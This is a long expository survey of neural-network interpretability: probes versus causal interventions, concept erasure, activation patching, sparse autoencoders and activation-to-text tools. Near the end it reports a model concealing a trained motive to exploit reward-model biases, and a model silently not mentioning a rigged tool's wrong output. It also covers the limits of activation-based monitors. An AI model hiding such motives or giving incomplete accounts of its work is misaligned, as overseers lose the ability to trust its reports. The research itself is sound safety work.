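A network can encode a property without using it to produce its output. Researchers often conclude that a network relies on a property because a probe can read it from a layer, assuming that the network encodes only what it needs. Another common mistake is to conclude that the network has discarded a property because its output no longer responds to it. To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change the activations that carry it and check whether the output changes as expected.

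Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that contains information it doesn't use. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the output because its outgoing weight is zero. The second unit, h₂, is always zero, so a probe can read nothing from it, although setting it to any other value would change the output. Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output.

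### Readable properties that the task does not need

Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes read verb tense from networks whose training task did not require it, repeated the experiment with subject and object number. Using the same kind of sentence pairs, they trained some networks only on pairs with singular subjects and others only on pairs with singular objects, and compared them with networks trained on a random sample of the same size. In one design, a probe read whether the subject was singular or plural with 78.8% accuracy after training on singular subjects alone, and with 79.5% after training on the random sample. For objects, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%. Chance is 50% for both.

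Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, accuracy again hardly depended on whether tense varied in the training data (63.1% without variation, 63.8% with it).

Minimizing the loss does not push a network to remove a property that never varies in training, as with the X-ray classifiers discussed earlier. Ravichander and colleagues therefore added a test with a property that does vary. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the label was whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained c with accuracy well above chance. Shrinking the network from 600 hidden units to 10 barely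 affected task accuracy but made c harder to detect, which fits the earlier analysis of narrow linear layers. The test had no untrained baseline, but wherever this information came from, the probe's success does not show whether the network needed it for the task.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. That is reasonable if the probe could have found the property in any form, but most probes are linear and can miss a property encoded nonlinearly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, linear probes could only weakly read the count from the image patches that contained objects, but changing those patches' activations affected the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same patches, but changing their activations no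 longer affected the answer. The network had apparently moved the count to a separate summary position by then and no longer used the copies left in the patches.

### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it from a layer should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the layer's activations.
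2. Project the activations onto the directions that the probe ignores, which removes everything it relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.
4. Pass the cleaned activations through the rest of the network and compare its output with the original.

In the three-unit network, this would set every unit to zero, and the output would be zero for every input. We could conclude that the network uses the layer's information about x, but not that it uses h₃ rather than h₁.

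Removing anything from a layer may hurt the network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. The second gives the network back the true value of the property and retrains the final step. If performance then recovers, losing that property can account for the damage.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy when they were visible in the input. The table shows how far removing each of six grammatical properties lowered this accuracy.

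| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
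| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not reduce the network's accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than random removal did, and giving the tags back to the network restored accuracy fully. The largest drop came from removing dependency relations, which describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses them. The procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, random removal reduced accuracy almost as much, and giving the relations back restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

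Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was close to zero (0.085). Six data points are too few to establish much, and the probe accuracies are hard to compare because guessing alone is 86% accurate for types of name. The contrast between phrase boundaries and parts of speech is more convincing than the correlation.

Removing the coarse part of speech should also make BERT choose words of the wrong category, and it did. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

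A network may still use a property even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Phrase boundaries mattered more when Elazar and colleagues removed them from BERT's middle layers than from its last layer, so the last-layer result does not show that BERT never uses them. The procedure also removes only what linear probes can read. When they removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points, because those layers could rebuild it from what remained. The earlier code for colour and match is an extreme case. Neither unit reveals the shape on its own, so linear erasure of shape would change nothing, and the next layer could still compute the shape.

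### Erasing one feature can damage another

Later methods remove less. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, erases a two-valued property by removing a single direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed 22 to 36 for each kind of phrase boundary. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations h, and let c be their covariance with the property. The edit is

h → μ + (I − W⁻¹aaᵀW)(h − μ), with W = Σ^(−1/2) and a = Wc/‖Wc‖.

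LEACE removes all covariance between the activations and the property, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. It also changes the activations as little as possible for a linear eraser. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes LEACE as a replacement for the repeated probes.

A small change to the activations can still harm other features. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) analyse two features, A and B, that point in opposite directions along the same axis of the hidden layer, so removing B's axis also removes A. More generally, if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is ρ, projecting out B's direction leaves A with only 1 − ρ² of its squared length. A skewed linear map can delete B and keep A intact unless ρ is 1 or −1, but it must magnify some activations by at least 1/√(1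 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99.

In 30 small autoencoders that represented features A and B in opposite directions, erasing B with LEACE raised the squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044. If a network performs worse after such an edit, the cause may be the loss of A rather than B. Restoring the true value of B, as Elazar and colleagues did, helps detect this because it does not restore A.

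### Swapping a property between inputs

Removing information tests only the prediction that something will get worse. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a more specific prediction. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves the activations being studied, and inserts them while the network processes another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If a layer supplies the location, then inserting its activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt should make the model complete the Colosseum prompt with Paris. If the answer stayed Rome or changed to Berlin, that would be evidence against this explanation.

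A swap can also be limited to one direction. For a unit vector v, it replaces the activations h with

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ comes from the other input. In the three-unit network, let x be 1 and take the replacement from x = 5. Swapping h₃ gives an output of 5, and swapping h₁ leaves it at 1.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, measure an account's success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the account predicts.

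*MUtE* (2026) derives optimal ways to erase a discrete property and shows that each also defines a way to swap one of its values for another. It finds that many properties in language models appear as a fixed shift of the activations. For these properties, adding the shift changes one value into the other, and moving the activations of both groups of inputs to the same place erases the difference.

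Both tests depend on the edit changing the intended property and little else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits on completeness (C), or how fully they change the target, and selectivity (S), or how little they change other properties. It combines the two as 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that does nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may be more complete but also cause more unintended changes, which makes it harder to tell what changed the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare four methods on two language models. Its own method always changed the target completely and usually had the highest combined score, although a competitor was more selective on one test of grammatical agreement. These scores come from probes,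 so they measure the quality of the edit, not whether the network uses the property.

Recent studies have repeatedly found that probes can read information that does not affect a model's behaviour. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on stories in which someone puts objects into boxes or takes them out. Probes could read tags for these operations at the words for both the object and the box. But of the tags the researchers erased, only the "removed" tag at the object's word affected the model's answer.

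*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones and split its direction into features found by a sparse autoencoder. The features most closely aligned with the probe were often not the ones the model relied on. Features chosen partly by how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as features chosen by alignment alone.

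### A swap that opens a dormant path

Even a successful swap can mislead about which information a network uses. In the three-unit network, take the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and again replace the value for x = 1 with the value for x = 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works as well as swapping h₃, although the network normally uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to compute its output. h₁ is readable but disconnected from the output. Its value differs between the two inputs, and the edit writes part of that difference into h₂, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

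Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that some of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, locate the first appearance of the repeated name. Heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name. Earlier research had also found that a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer between these two groups of heads contributes little to the task.

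The researchers trained one direction in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after it, so that swapping along either direction would make the model act as if the names had changed places. The table shows how much of the model's log-odds preference for the right name each swap removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A removal above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name after the swap.

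| What the swap replaced | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, disconnected part left out | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, disconnected part left out | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

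The MLP layer has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The trained direction depended on these dimensions, and leaving them out removed most of its effect. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. If the layer normally supplied the names' positions, this swap should have worked at least as well as swapping one direction. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

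Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They interpret a switching rate of about 4% as a failure to find anything, and argue that log-odds can exaggerate success. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference measured in log-odds falls by half, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so three parts that each remove half the preference could together reverse it.

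The reply also argues that the test for disconnected parts would reject even h₃ in the three-unit network. The part of h₃'s direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the reply calculates that a swap along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. But the formula for a swap requires a vector of unit length, and this one is shorter. Scaled to unit length, it gives the full 5. The misleading direction also passes the test once its connected part is scaled to unit length, because with a single output both connected parts point the same way. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions.

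The two groups hardly disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, which switched the model's answer 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP layer. Counting only switched answers would have avoided the mistake in this task, but not in a test of factual recall. In that test, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that changed the model's answers, for example from Paris to Rome, even though swapping the whole layer had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others.

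Testing directions on new examples is necessary but not enough, because the misleading direction in the name task generalised to new names and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. A search for effective directions can therefore succeed in a layer with no learned weights, so it needs a random baseline as much as a probe does.

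### A silent output

Even in very small networks, a hidden layer can encode a property that the output ignores, so we can't infer from the output alone that the layer lacks it. Samanta and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress 16 features, each usually zero, into four hidden units and reconstruct them through ReLU outputs. Features A and B have opposite directions in the hidden layer, as in the example of erasure above. After ordinary training, the researchers added a penalty on B's output, which taught the network to keep that output near zero.

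With the encoder fixed, B's output no longer separated inputs with B from inputs without it. Its AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than one without, averaged 0.505 over 100 networks (chance is 0.5). Restoring one number, the bias of B's output, to its value before the suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815. At a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 1%, the output then detected 35.5% of the inputs with B.

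The recovery is possible because the information is lost only at the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose B's output before the ReLU is 0.5 times B's magnitude, minus 0.5 times A's, plus a bias of −0.6. When only B is present, with magnitude 0.8, this gives −0.2, so the output after the ReLU is zero. Raising the bias to −0.1 gives 0.3 for the same input, and the output is still zero when only A is present.

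A larger output does not by itself show recovery. If we replace the ReLU with the absolute value and leave the bias at −0.6, the output is 0.2 for B alone but 1.0 for A alone. In the experiments, this change made the output much larger but lowered the AUROC to 0.159, far worse than guessing.

The fixed encoder guaranteed that B stayed in the hidden layer, so this experiment does not show that training tends to preserve a suppressed feature. When the encoder was trained as well, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did not recover B (AUROC 0.501). To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks with a silenced output, unfroze the encoder and trained it on different parts of the loss. The last two columns give the AUROC of probes on the hidden layer. The tree probe combines many small decision trees and can pick up nonlinear patterns.

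| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B, even without a penalty on B's own output, provided that B appeared in the inputs. B is independent of the other features, so it cannot help to reconstruct them, but in a crowded hidden layer it interferes with their reconstruction. This interference adds (σ²/n)vᵀHv to the loss, where v is B's direction, σ² is B's variance, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent shrinks the components of v that affect those outputs and leaves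 the rest unchanged.

This can lead a network to remove irrelevant variation even when training doesn't penalize it for retaining information. In the earlier linear network with a fixed readout, such variation disappeared only from the unit that fed the output.

Even here, the tree probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.718. Adding noise at 10% of the hidden layer's original scale reduced this to 0.506, close to chance, so the remaining information about B was faint. The effect of suppression also depends on the output's activation function. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets small negative values through, suppression shrank B's output by about 95%, but the output still ranked the inputs about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851.

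### Equal roles, unequal variance

The most visible properties that a network uses are not necessarily the most important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained multilayer perceptrons to compute two independent features of 32 binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output, so the two were equally important to the computation.

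Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who simplified the network to those two components would have missed half of what it does.

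The researchers changed the network's activations to confirm that it used both features. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the network's answer for that feature. The other answer stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change, because the activations for its two values lie closer together.

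Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over different intermediate patterns. Training the hard feature first and also counting every pattern of its four inputs eliminated the gap. Common features took up more variance than rare ones, and in transformers, features reported earlier in the output took up more than later ones.

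The bias does not always favour what is easiest to learn. When networks were trained to report the colour, shape and texture of objects, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape accounted for the most in ResNets, even though both types learned colour fastest.

Probe accuracy does not measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each property accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model from which probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures do not show which property contributes more to the activations, so the paper reverses the probe and predicts the activations from the properties to measure each one's share. However, Lampinen and colleagues' results show that a property with a small share can matter as much to the output as one with a large share.

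Comparisons between networks are biased in the same way. When a network was trained on both features, its activations were much like those of a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from those of one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, even though the networks trained on easy features could not do the hard tasks at all.

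## Sparse autoencoders as accounts of another network

In a popular interpretability method, researchers use a sparse autoencoder to describe another network. They run a trained network, such as a language model, on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer. They then train the autoencoder, without labels, to reproduce these activations from a code in which only a few units are active at once. They treat the code units as an inventory of what the first network represents. One problem is that the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations, and their largest components are not always the ones that matter most to the first network's output.

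### From an activation to a few code units

The method assumes superposition, the idea that a layer represents many more features than it has units. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each feature is a direction, and an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of the few features present. The encoder computes the code z = f(Wx + b), where f is ReLU or a similar function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder has one direction dⱼ for each code unit and outputs x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ plus a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

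E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁],

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active units. The code is typically 16 to 64 times as long as the activation vector.

Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three code units, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the two-unit description and 5λ for the one-unit description, so the loss favours the one-unit description even if the 3 and the 4 encode separate facts that the network uses for different purposes.

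A person or a language model then looks for what is common to the texts that activate each code unit most strongly, and labels the unit accordingly. The labels play no part in the training.

### What the loss ignores

Suppose an activation is 3a + 0.5b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. The later layers ignore a and multiply the component along b by 10, so the output is 5. If the code can have only one active unit, the reconstruction loss selects a unit for a, which reproduces 97% of the activation's squared length but changes the output to 0. A unit for b would keep the output at 5 but reproduce only 3% of the squared length.

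The penalty has a similar effect. It shrinks each component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. With λ = 1, it reduces a to 2.5 and removes b.

More generally, a small reconstruction error e changes the output by about Je, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each activation. The loss penalises ‖e‖², which treats all directions alike, but the size of the change in the output depends on ‖Je‖². The two measures rank errors the same way only if the later layers are equally sensitive in every direction. Linear autoencoders had the same problem with images, because they kept what explained the most pixel variance, while the label depended on other features.

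### Putting the reconstruction back

Researchers can measure what a sparse autoencoder misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions while the network runs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum posts, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how code units in different layers interact requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further.

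The estimate comes from extrapolating curves that relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it. In a reply, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agreed that such a comparison makes sense but said the right curve is usually hard to find.

Most papers report a more flattering number called loss recovered, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstructions with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.5 with the reconstructions and to 12 with zeros. The reconstructions raise the loss only 5% as much as the zeros do, so the score is 95%. But a rise of 0.5 can undo a great deal of training in a good model. Bushnaq notes that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

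### Random networks and random dictionaries

If code units reveal what a network has learned, units from an untrained network should be worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 units per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the unit, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words in sample texts activated it.

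In the largest model, the explanations worked about as well for random weights as for trained ones. The gap between the two was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so high scores were not guaranteed.

Random weights preserve much of the input, which is why probes could also read colour from untrained networks. If an input is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same code z but new directions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at its initial weights, one autoencoder unit responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about coaches or shoes. The unit corresponds to something present in the layer, but it reflects the vocabulary rather than anything the model learned.

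Heap and colleagues did find another measure that separated trained from random networks, which was how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, while units from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The paper therefore concludes that average explanation scores don't capture an important difference, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. It also cites a study of chess-playing transformers in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

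Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 entries and was built from a set of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had the correct number of units. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the best, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance. Sparse autoencoders can therefore recover the true features in some conditions, but their reconstruction error does not show whether they have.

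The researchers also trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with some parts fixed at random values. One baseline had random decoder directions and another had random encoder weights. A third let the decoder directions change, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
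|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of the units' explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading concepts from single units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A short calculation shows that the third baseline is typically too restricted to match a given feature closely. The autoencoders had 73,728 code units for activations with 2,304 entries. If the starting directions are spread evenly, the one closest to any given feature typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, and training can raise this to about 0.67 at most. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.8 for a close match in their artificial data. Yet this baseline explained only 6% less variance than the fully trained version, and its explanations were about as accurate.

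These baselines are only partly random, since each still trains part of the autoencoder. With so many units, even random directions can describe most activations. The results show that an autoencoder can score well on the standard tests without finding the directions the network uses.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder codes with simple probes trained on the original activations and found that the codes gave no consistent advantage. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders learn different features in different training runs on the same data. If two sets of features reconstruct the activations equally well, the reconstruction error cannot show which set, if either, matches the features the network uses.

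### Matching effects instead of activations

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the loss to address variance that the network ignores. They inserted the reconstruction into the network and minimised the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), between the original next-token probabilities p and the probabilities q produced with the reconstruction. In the 3a + 0.5b example, this loss is zero for a unit that keeps b, so a drops out of the code.

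These end-to-end autoencoders preserved more of the network's performance than standard ones, which is unsurprising because their loss rewards it directly. They also needed fewer units overall and fewer active units per input, which suggests that standard autoencoders use part of their code for variation that hardly affects the network's output. The end-to-end autoencoders' units were no harder to interpret.

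A code that preserves a network's output may not reflect how the network computes it. The three-unit network from the previous section has hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. A reconstruction of (0, x/2, 0) gives exactly the same output, x, but gets it from h₂, which is always 0 in the original network, instead of from h₃.

A transcoder is instead trained to take the input to a part of the network, usually an MLP layer, and produce that part's output through a sparse code. The inputs that activate a unit and what the unit adds to the output together describe a step in a computation. A transcoder can leave out anything in the input that doesn't affect the MLP layer's output, but it must still reproduce parts of the output that don't affect later layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder units are easier to interpret than those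 of sparse autoencoders. But units can be easy to interpret even when the network is random, so this result does not show that transcoders are closer to the network's computation.

Researchers can also build a replacement model from transcoders and map how its units influence one another in an attribution graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example from 2025, in which researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a unit for Texas became active before the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed that unit and activated one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

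Šekrst and Geld object that such a graph describes the replacement model, which could produce the original's outputs by a different computation. They accept that the intervention partly answers this objection, because the original model gave the new answer. A precise prediction, such as Sacramento, is also better evidence than an average editing score, on which partly random autoencoders did as well as trained ones.

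### Units as sources of hypotheses

One argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal properties nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only the property it was trained to find. Early examples include units for DNA sequences and legal terminology. If researchers use the units only to suggest hypotheses, and test each hypothesis by another method, the set of units need not be complete or unique.

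*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph suggested that the model had already computed the answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" from that calculation had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

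However, a sparse autoencoder's inventory of units does not show what is missing from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could uncover a model's hidden motive. The model had learned to exploit known biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to conceal this. The sparse autoencoder had units for individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general, and it did not reliably help the agent find the motive. In earlier work on the same problem, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data used to create the hidden motive, but not with one whose training data lacked the relevant documents.

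### Practice in late 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to describe networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DeepMind team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

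According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is using such tools to build production monitors, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Other researchers have returned to the network's own neurons, the hidden units of its MLP layers. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with later design improvements and no change in size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find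 that neurons in language models are sparsely active and that short descriptions can predict their behaviour.

Using neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features would avoid reconstruction error, because a neuron is already part of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons could be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labels. Researchers still have to check that a neuron's description is right and that the neuron affects the behaviour in question.

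The Jacobian lens reads concepts from a middle layer using Jacobians, which measure how a small change there would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. This comes closer than reconstruction to measuring what the network uses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and fitting a separate Jacobian to each group, which revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But the method still relies on averages, and a concept that usually affects the output may not do so in a particular case.

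### Activations translated into text

One way to translate activations into text is to train a language model to answer questions about them, as *LatentQA* does. Training such a model requires activations whose content the researchers already know. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this requirement by using English text as its code. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

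E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the verbalizer is then penalised for drifting from that style. The trained NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

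An NLA's loss therefore has the same weakness as a sparse autoencoder's, since it rewards a text for identifying the activation even if the text misdescribes what the network does with it. Šekrst and Geld imagine a text stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without increasing the loss.

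Even an accurate description of an activation may describe only the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat earlier activation-to-text methods at extracting features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full input would also do well on their tests. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce false descriptions by reconstructing the source text from the activation and then having a separate model answer questions about it. Readers can inspect the reconstruction, but it cannot by itself show which parts of the input the network used.

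*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the text separates true claims from false ones. The reconstructor of a published NLA compared the text for an activation with texts for activations from other conversations, and it ranked the right text higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a version of the right text with one false claim about the conversation, the reconstructor ranked the true version higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 comparisons, which is compatible with chance (50%). The test did not cover claims about the model's own reasoning, which are harder to check.

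*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. The definition explicitly doesn't consider whether the claim describes the later computation, so a perfectly faithful text could consist entirely of information the network never uses.

Testing whether a model uses the information in an activation requires an intervention, and an NLA makes this convenient because its text can be edited. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to mention mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with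 the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning of rhymes. The information may be readable at one layer while another layer has more effect on the output.

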